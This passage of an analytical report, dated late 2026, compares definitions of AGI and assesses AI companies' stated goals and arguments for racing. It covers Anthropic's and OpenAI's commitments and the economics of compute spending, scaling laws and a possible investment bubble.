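Chen and colleagues deny that intelligence requires a body and call the demand for one an "anthropocentric bias". They cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for his physical limitations. Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, points out that their own definition compares AI with human abilities, so they can hardly object when others do the same. But the definition says "cognitive tasks", and most people would not count carrying a ladder as one. Physical skill is essential only if AGI means AI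 that can replace workers in general.

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) reject any comparison between AI and individual people. They argue that human intelligence is social and collective, since even exceptional scientists depend on a shared language and the work of earlier generations, whereas AI systems process information in isolation. Their description of AI is out of date, because groups of agents now divide up research and criticise one another's work. Their point about people is sound, but it raises the standard from matching one person to matching a whole society. Few individuals would meet that standard, which is closer to DeepMind's definition of superintelligence than to any common definition of AGI.

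### The answer under each definition

| Definition of AGI | Met by December 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, for several years | Language models can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words |
| Breadth and depth like an individual's (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | The best models perform at expert level in many fields |
| At least the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks (Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI") | Probably | Models are strong in most subjects, but nobody has fixed the list of tasks or the share required |
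| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not on published scores | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing memories, and newer models have no published score |
| At least the human median in ten mental faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Unknown | Nobody has carried out the full set of tests |
| Learning anything as efficiently as a person (Chollet) | Not shown | Astra learned new games in few moves, but only after training on far more data than a person sees |
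| Replacing people across industrial and military work (Gubrud) | No | Much of this work needs capable robots or long periods without supervision |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | No | Agents complete only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and many jobs are physical |
| Ability to earn about $100 billion in profits (OpenAI and Microsoft) | No longer relevant | The companies removed AGI from their contract in April 2026 |

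The answer is most often yes if AGI is defined by what a model can do in a single session, and usually no if the definition requires a system to work for months, learn from the experience, or do physical work. Someone who wants to know whether AI can explain a contract and someone who wants to know whether it can run a law firm could both ask if AGI exists, but they would need different answers.

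### Is AGI a useful goal?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. One reason is that people who use the same word can wrongly assume they agree, so they do not discuss which goals they want to pursue. Choosing which abilities count as intelligence also involves social and ethical values, even when researchers present the choice as purely technical.

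A vague goal can lead to bad science too. If nobody has said in advance what result would count against a claim, a researcher can interpret almost any result as progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a claim that a model had shown "imagination" because it could link objects to their wider visual context. Developers of general-purpose tools can also put off deciding what a product is for, which makes it hard to test. A system that is supposed to do anything has no equivalent to checking whether a bridge will hold a stated load.

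They also argue that incentives and luck can determine which goals researchers choose. Prizes and publicity reward high benchmark scores even if those scores are weak evidence of practical usefulness, and they suspect that Chollet's tests have also encouraged this. Because computing is expensive, a few large companies have most of the influence over the field's direction. They recommend setting many specific goals instead of one, and involving more disciplines and the people AI will affect.

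Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition would make AGI a good research goal. They concede that the Levels of AGI proposal avoids some of these problems, but they think the word now has too many utopian and dystopian associations for any definition to control. They also believe that one grand aim tends to crowd out others.

An imprecise goal can still be useful. Doctors have no exact definition of health, and this has not held back medical research much. The goal Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest, supporting and benefiting human beings, is even less precise than AGI. DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build AGI without an agreed definition, and they produced AlphaFold and ChatGPT along the way. However, AlphaFold came from work on a specific problem with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of research Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

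Vagueness about what counts as AGI does more harm when someone claims to have built it. Researchers can work towards general abilities for decades without deciding exactly where to stop, but Microsoft's lawyers needed to know when the company's rights would end. Companies could answer much of the objection to vagueness by stating which definition they are using and publishing the test results behind their claim.

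## What the companies say they are building, and why

Most leading AI companies say their goal is to build AGI or superintelligence, and many of their leaders have published essays explaining why. Their reasons include curing disease and keeping less careful people from controlling a dangerous technology.

### Stated goals

| Developer | Stated goal | Main reason given | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Prosperity for everyone, with power spread widely | 2018, restated April 2026 |
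| Google DeepMind | AGI, built responsibly | Progress in science and medicine | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", built safely | Curing disease, and showing that a careful company can succeed | 2023 to 2026 |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Helping people pursue their own goals | July 2025 |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | Solving problems in fields such as medicine and energy, under human control | November 2025 |
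| xAI | AI that helps people understand the universe | Curiosity | July 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence, and no other product | Keeping safety work free of commercial pressure | June 2024 |
| DeepSeek (China) | AGI | Curiosity, and ending China's role as a follower in technology | 2023 and 2024 |
| Alibaba (China) | Superintelligence, with AGI as a step towards it | Solving problems in medicine, materials and energy | September 2025 |

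Companies that use similar words can have different goals. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Microsoft's goal sounds more ambitious but is narrower in scope. Mustafa Suleyman, who set up its superintelligence team, wants systems that are mostly aimed at particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that have strict limits on their autonomy. A system that far outperformed doctors at diagnosis but could do little else would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense.

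Meta uses the word "personal" to describe who would control the technology. In a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described an assistant that knows each user's goals. He contrasted this with centrally controlled systems that would automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to release nothing until its superintelligence was ready, so it would not have to compete for customers. By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure of this plan, because he thought gradual releases would let the public see how powerful AI was becoming.

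Fletcher and Khan describe a test for "transformative AI", the term preferred by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who devised the test. An AI passes the test for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would consider AI transformative once it could pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. AI could do this well before it met the usual threshold, which is changing society as much as the industrial revolution did.

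### A "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI". He defined it in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and programming. It would be able to use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and to work alone for days or weeks. It would have no body, but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

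This is much more than human-level AI. DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence is roughly the work 20,000 experts do in ten years. A million copies of an AI running at ten times human speed could do fifty times that much in one year, if they could divide the work and cooperate.

In January 2026, Amodei expected it within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that such a system might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Today's agents meet parts of the definition, since they can use ordinary software and finish some tasks that take a person a week, but they do not yet have expert judgment across most fields.

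### Medicine, curiosity, money and national advantage

Amodei trained as a biologist and gives medicine as his first reason for working on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

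The timetable is doubtful, because drug trials take years however quickly an AI thinks. It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires a general system. AlphaFold helped biologists even though it does only one kind of task, and a set of specialised programs might find many cures with less risk of anyone losing control of them. Amodei's best answer would be that research also involves choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting surprising results, which call for broad ability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

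Sam Altman of OpenAI puts more weight on ending scarcity. In *Our principles* (2026), he predicts that cheap, capable AI will let people create wealth in new ways, though governments may need new economic models to share it. He says this is why OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is still relatively small. He also wants people to hold power "in a decentralized way". Data centres that only a few companies can afford seem to conflict with that aim, as heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also notes. Giving everyone access to a model spreads its benefits, but its owner still decides what it will do and how much to charge.

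Curiosity is the main reason that DeepSeek and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, give for building AGI. Musk has also argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would keep humanity alive, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. This is a weak guarantee, because an AI could keep people alive out of interest without giving them good lives, as scientists do with laboratory mice.

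Companies rarely mention profit in their mission statements, but they discuss it with investors. Before its stock market launch in November 2026, Anthropic described a potential market of $30 trillion (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), about a quarter of the world's annual economic output. The launch raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). A company can want this money and still be sincere about its other reasons, since training a frontier model costs more than most charities could raise. But the profit motive makes it hard for outsiders to tell which reason a company would follow if they conflicted.

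AI company leaders in both the United States and China cite national advantage as a reason for their work. Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China could not remain a follower forever.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

Anthropic thinks AI could be catastrophic, but gives a further reason for building it: powerful AI may be coming regardless, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The company calls this a "calculated bet". A forum commenter, kouteiheika, quotes that passage with some scorn and thinks the real danger is that the rich and powerful will keep the technology for themselves.

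The argument has five premises:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not this company takes part.
2. The danger depends on how developers build it.
3. A careful company can reduce the danger more from the frontier than from outside.
4. This benefit is greater than the harm the company does by speeding up the field.
5. The company will stay careful when caution becomes expensive.

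A single company can do almost nothing over a short period to prevent AGI from arriving. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and a commercial race began anyway.

The premise is much weaker for the industry as a whole. Each of five companies may be right that the other four would continue without it, but all five could still stop if they made a binding agreement. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Human cloning provides some precedent. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since 1996, but many countries forbid cloning people, and no one is known to have done it. A ban on AI would be harder to maintain, because AI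 offers far more money and military power than cloning people does.

Amodei's own proposals assume that the date can change. He wants democratic governments and companies to limit the speed of AI development together, and Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The word "infeasible" supports the claim that someone will build the technology anyway, but "undesirable" means that he would want it even if everyone could agree to stop, because of its benefits and because he thinks developers can make it safe. Much of his case therefore does not depend on the technology being inevitable.

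A new AI company probably speeds up its rivals, and several were started by people who had reasons to distrust the existing companies. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the seven left mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later started xAI, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence.

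In 2023 Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, beginning with Claude 3 Opus in 2024. By September 2026, Karpf considered Anthropic the leader of the race. Amodei now concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured by how much, so the claim that the benefits outweigh this acceleration is a judgment.

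**Does a lead make AI safer?** Anthropic argues first that safety researchers need frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. These are good reasons to give safety researchers access to frontier models, but they do not show that the researchers must work for a company that sells such models. Amodei now proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so. Outside evaluators would still depend on a developer being willing to grant that access.

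Another supposed benefit is influence, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. His account is the only evidence for this effect, but rivals have also copied Anthropic publicly. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon produced similar ones. But if the company with the strictest policy relaxes it, rivals have less reason to keep theirs.

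A company that is ahead can also use its lead to be more cautious. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and it delayed training its next model in November. But he thinks greatly reducing the risk requires "an extra year or two" of safety work, and leading companies are usually only months ahead of one another. A company that paused alone for a year would lose its lead long before it finished the work. Amodei estimates that most of the extra time has to come from agreements between companies or from laws.

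The value of a careful leader also depends on how hard the safety problem is. In 2023 Anthropic described three possibilities. If safety is easy, less careful developers will probably manage it too. If it is practically impossible, a careful company cannot build superintelligence safely either, and Anthropic said its role would then be to prove the danger and sound the alarm. A careful leader matters most in the middle case, where safety is possible but takes serious effort. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

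In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is unsure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than others. But he thinks that if you do, you must also "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". This seems the right test, because a company that justifies its work this way is presenting the race as a misfortune it would end if it could. By this test, Amodei's proposals for legislation count in Anthropic's favour, though any lobbying to weaken safety laws would count heavily against it.

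### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018 OpenAI addressed the problem of racing differently, by promising to stop competing under certain conditions. Its 2026 principles do not include that promise.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | Principles, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The same |
| A careful rival close to AGI | Stop competing with it and start assisting it | Expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems |
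| Duty | "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | No equivalent |
| Power | Avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate it | Resist its concentration, and use democratic processes for key decisions |
| Openness | Publish less research over time, for safety and security | Release AI in stages so that society can adapt |

Under the Charter, the rival had to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise was always easy to escape, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and would work out the details case by case. It could also avoid triggering the promise by staying ahead. OpenAI's president thinks the company has already reached AGI, so he would presumably say that no rival can now get there first.

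Even so, the promise mattered, because it committed OpenAI to putting the outcome above its own success. Collaborating with rivals for a time is a much smaller sacrifice than joining one of them. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that the new principles leave the promise out. In them, Altman commits to being open about when, how and why the principles change, but he does not mention the earlier promise.

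He explained part of his thinking on his blog that month. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology so that no one has the ring. On this view, helping a single careful project to win would be a mistake, because it would create the concentrated power he fears. That is a coherent reason to drop the promise, but it fits less well with the original concern in the Charter, that competition would leave too little time for safety. More competitors tend to make that problem worse.

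OpenAI still discusses the danger. In June, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to have the government's AI testing centre test the most capable models and prioritise monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would give the government more information but would not oblige OpenAI to slow down.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. They said the company used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that served it.

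The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several Fields medallists. Researchers who want to stop the development of superintelligence signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement to speed up AI. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Such a mixed group probably agrees on little beyond distrust of Anthropic, so the number of signatures is better evidence of the company's reputation than of the safety of its models.

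*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic had presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and, in February, had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The dropped commitments are directly relevant to the premise that a careful company will stay careful under pressure. A promise to pause unilaterally is most useful when rivals are close behind, which is also when it is hardest to keep.

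Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement by name. A spokesperson responded to the wider criticism in Nolan's article ten days later, saying the company had sought to make safety "something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. At the end of November, Amodei acknowledged "many mistakes" but said that Anthropic's record supported its strategy. He described that strategy as setting an example that other companies feel pressure to follow, and rejected the idea that it means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

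These replies do not address the dropped commitments. But one weakness of the statement is that its introduction singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company, while saying that its rivals are also racing to build superintelligence. This is a fair complaint about honesty, but it could backfire as a way to reduce risk, because companies could avoid the criticism by making no safety promises. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Nolan a reason to focus on Anthropic that is unrelated to branding: many researchers he knows think it is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

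### Who benefits from talk of inevitability?

Some critics distrust claims that superintelligence is coming. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published in *Noema* in December 2025, James O'Sullivan argues that calling it inevitable benefits the people who sell it. If superintelligence seems certain to arrive, investors have a reason to fund it now, governments may feel that they can only prepare for it, and the companies building it become the natural experts to consult. Warnings that it might end the world can also help sell it, because they imply that it would be very powerful.

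Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions of AGI "political instruments" because each emphasizes abilities that suit the company's business. OpenAI's definition, for example, refers to economically valuable work, which is what its customers pay for.

Companies might exaggerate for the reasons the critique gives, but a profitable claim can still be true. The idea of superintelligence is decades older than the companies. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when nobody had such a product to sell. Many of the people most worried about superintelligence today want governments to ban it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety in September 2026 and later joined a protest outside the company's headquarters, with no obvious commercial motive for doing either.

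Results also give some support to the companies' forecasts, suggesting that they are more than a sales pitch. In 2023 Anthropic admitted that almost everyone who had said they were working on one of history's biggest developments had been wrong, "often laughably so", but said AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. Three years later, Anthropic's AI had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and agents could finish some week-long software tasks.

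The critique is stronger against the word "inevitable". Rapid progress so far shows that companies can build more capable AI if they keep spending, but it doesn't show that they have to, or that governments have to let them. When the head of an AI company says stopping is infeasible, he is also describing a decision he has some power to change.

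## How investors' money becomes computing power and capability

Computing power is the main cost of building frontier AI. A developer raises money, buys or rents chips, trains a model on them and charges people to use it. Revenue and new investment then pay for more chips and a stronger model. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion, about four-fifths of the combined total, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models.

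### Scaling laws

Developers can predict part of what a bigger training run will achieve. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as compute increases:

L(C) = E + A × (C/C₀)^(−α)

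Here *C* is the compute used and *C₀* is a reference amount. *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. *A* is the avoidable loss at the reference amount, and *α* determines how quickly the avoidable loss shrinks. The table uses invented but realistic values of 1.7 for *E*, 0.2 for *A* and 0.15 for *α*.

| Compute | Cost if the first run costs $10 million | Avoidable loss | Total loss |
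|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $10 million | 0.200 | 1.900 |
| 10× | $100 million | 0.142 | 1.842 |
| 100× | $1 billion | 0.100 | 1.800 |
| 1,000× | $10 billion | 0.071 | 1.771 |

Halving the avoidable loss takes a hundred times as much compute. At a loss of 1.9, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens, and a thousandfold increase in compute lowers that number only to 5.9. That is a small drop for $10 billion, but small reductions in loss have gone with large gains in usefulness. Most tokens are easy to predict, so the remaining improvement comes largely from the hard ones, such as the answer at the end of a calculation.

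The size of those gains is harder to predict. Genewein and colleagues say scaling laws have worked very well over a limited range, though simple versions have sometimes failed. They do not know whether an exponential rise in compute will produce exponential growth in ability, steady growth, or something in between.

Loss also does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's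 internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149.

METR estimates that OpenAI's model loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured ability. Researchers disagree about why.

### The growth of effective compute

Chips, budgets and algorithms have all improved at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of each from trends over the past decade.

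| Source of growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| Chips do more calculation per dollar | 1.5 |
| Companies spend more on chips | 2.5 |
| Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result | 3 |
| **Effective compute** | **11.25** |

If a company spends 2.5 times as much on chips as it did the year before, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, it gets 3.75 times as many operations. If its algorithms also need only a third as many operations for the same work, it can do 11.25 times as much work. Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10. Tenfold growth every year would mean a thousandfold increase in three years and a ten-billionfold increase in ten, by which time anyone who can run one copy of a model today could run more copies than there are people on Earth.

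Spending is the factor least likely to keep growing at this rate. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about $730 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. If that grew 2.5 times a year, it would reach $28 trillion in 2030, or nearly a quarter of the world's current economic output. Their combined spending in the third quarter was 1.84 times the figure a year earlier, so growth may already be below the long-run trend.

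If spending levelled off, improvements in chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. Assuming a slightly lower factor of 4, Genewein and colleagues calculate that a job needing $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues measured algorithmic progress across many tests. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so the researchers placed models and tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They then used data on training compute to separate the gains due to bigger training runs from those due to better software. According to Epoch AI's article of the same name, the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Replacing the 3 in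 DeepMind's calculation with 6 would raise the growth of effective compute to 22.5 times a year.

Other methods produce very different estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. This measures how quickly developers can match an existing ability. Catching up can be easier than moving ahead, partly because a developer can train a new model on a stronger one's answers.

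In a controlled experiment, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models using different combinations of the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the other estimates, but the experiment excluded later stages of training, and its largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations. Some improvements may increase efficiency only in much larger models.

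Kaplan says algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains in ability. As evidence, he disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may be exceptions.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is not very expensive by the industry's standards. If one chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 32,000 of them would finish in about three months. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $140 million. Ten such runs would cost only a seventh of the $9.7 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure for research in half a year. Much of the rest presumably went on experiments, generating training data, and models that never became products. Finding better algorithms also takes a great deal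 of compute, so the importance of algorithms is no reason for investors to stop buying chips.

Better algorithms weaken laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁵ in about two years. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects algorithmic progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research.

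### The money in late 2026

Four companies do much of the building. The figures below, mostly from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), are for capital spending, meaning purchases of long-lasting assets such as data centres and servers.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
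| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$210 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

Some of this spending is not for AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's quarterly spending was outside its cloud division. But the forecasts have risen from about $640 billion in January, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

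Companies have to earn back the cost of this equipment quickly. Alphabet said about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. If chips keep improving by a factor of 1.5 each year, a dollar will buy about 11 times as much computing by the end of that period. A company that leaves its chips idle for two years while it waits for customers loses much of their value.

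Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its accounts show the customer's side of this market. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives these figures from the company's share prospectus.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
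| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations, and would have made an operating profit without those charges. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of debt that lenders could exchange for shares.

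Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, the $895.4 billion would come to about $90 billion a year, while annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to keep growing to pay for what the company has already ordered.

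Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading after its public offering in November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The new shareholders have little control, because Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The filing also requires the company to balance shareholders' interests against its public mission.

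### The investor's bet

Most of the possible profit would come from doing work that employers now pay people to do. The International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive about 52% of the world's income. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so labour income is about $60 trillion. The $30 trillion market that Anthropic described to investors would be about half of that.

Suppose AI eventually does 20% of this work, by value. Suppose also that AI developers and the companies that run their data centres keep 10% of that value as profit, and customers get the rest through lower prices. The yearly profit would be $60 trillion × 0.2 × 0.1, or $1.2 trillion. If this has a 30% chance of happening, and there is no profit otherwise, the expected profit is $360 billion a year.

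An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay ten times a steady yearly profit, or $3.6 trillion. If the profits start in ten years, they are worth less today, so the investor divides by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which leaves $1.4 trillion. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low, central and high guess | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work automated | 10%, 20%, 50% | $0.7, $1.4, $3.5 trillion |
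| Share of its value kept as profit | 2%, 10%, 25% | $0.3, $1.4, $3.5 trillion |
| Chance of success | 15%, 30%, 60% | $0.7, $1.4, $2.8 trillion |
| Years until profits start | 15, 10, 5 | $0.9, $1.4, $2.2 trillion |

Doubling any of the first three numbers doubles the result, but the share kept as profit matters most because it is the hardest to guess. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their inventions created. A company with no close rival might keep much more.

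The central guesses do not justify current prices. They imply that the whole industry's profits are worth less than Anthropic alone was after its first day of trading, and about as much as two years of capital spending by the four largest builders. Investors must expect a larger share of the value, earlier profits or a higher chance of success than these guesses assume. They may also expect AI to do things that nobody is paid to do now, in which case current wages would not limit the market.

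### Is it a bubble?

A bubble exists when people pay far more for an asset than its future earnings can justify. The main reason to suspect a bubble in AI is that its price falls so quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test has fallen by 5 to 10 times a year since 2023, and another of 13 times a year. If prices fell tenfold each year, work that costs a customer $1 million today would cost $10,000 in two years, so a developer that stopped improving its models would soon have almost nothing of value to sell.

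Rivals speed this up. If matching an existing ability becomes 16 to 60 times cheaper in a year, as MIRI estimates, an advance that took $100 million of computing would cost a rival $2–6 million to match one year later. Genewein and colleagues expect the work that today's models can do to become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers. Customers would gain a great deal, but the share that suppliers keep as profit could fall towards the bottom of the investor's table.

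So far, Anthropic has avoided most of this loss by selling better models. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, but revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. Customers seem willing to pay for the best available model even when a slightly worse one is much cheaper. That makes sense in fields such as cybersecurity, where a defender needs to keep up with the attackers' AI, but it is less clear that an accounting firm will always need the newest model.

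Circular deals make demand harder to judge. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's chips. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. Kahn reports that Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to those three and SpaceXAI, so a large part of their expected sales depends on one young company.

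About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. As of June, Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. The company is trying to move customers to contracts with fixed minimum payments.

The builders are also running short of spare cash. Free cash flow is the money a company has left after paying its running costs and capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that the four builders' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier, and it was negative in the third quarter for all except Microsoft. Companies with negative free cash flow have to use their savings, sell shares or borrow. Meta is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects and will rent the buildings from 2028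 and 2029, leaving it with a long-term obligation much like a debt. Alphabet has $924 billion in future purchase commitments. If demand fell, these companies could cancel new plans but would still have to pay for most of what they had agreed to buy.

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day in October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Search revenue had grown more slowly than analysts expected, and some feared that AI was taking business from Google's main product.

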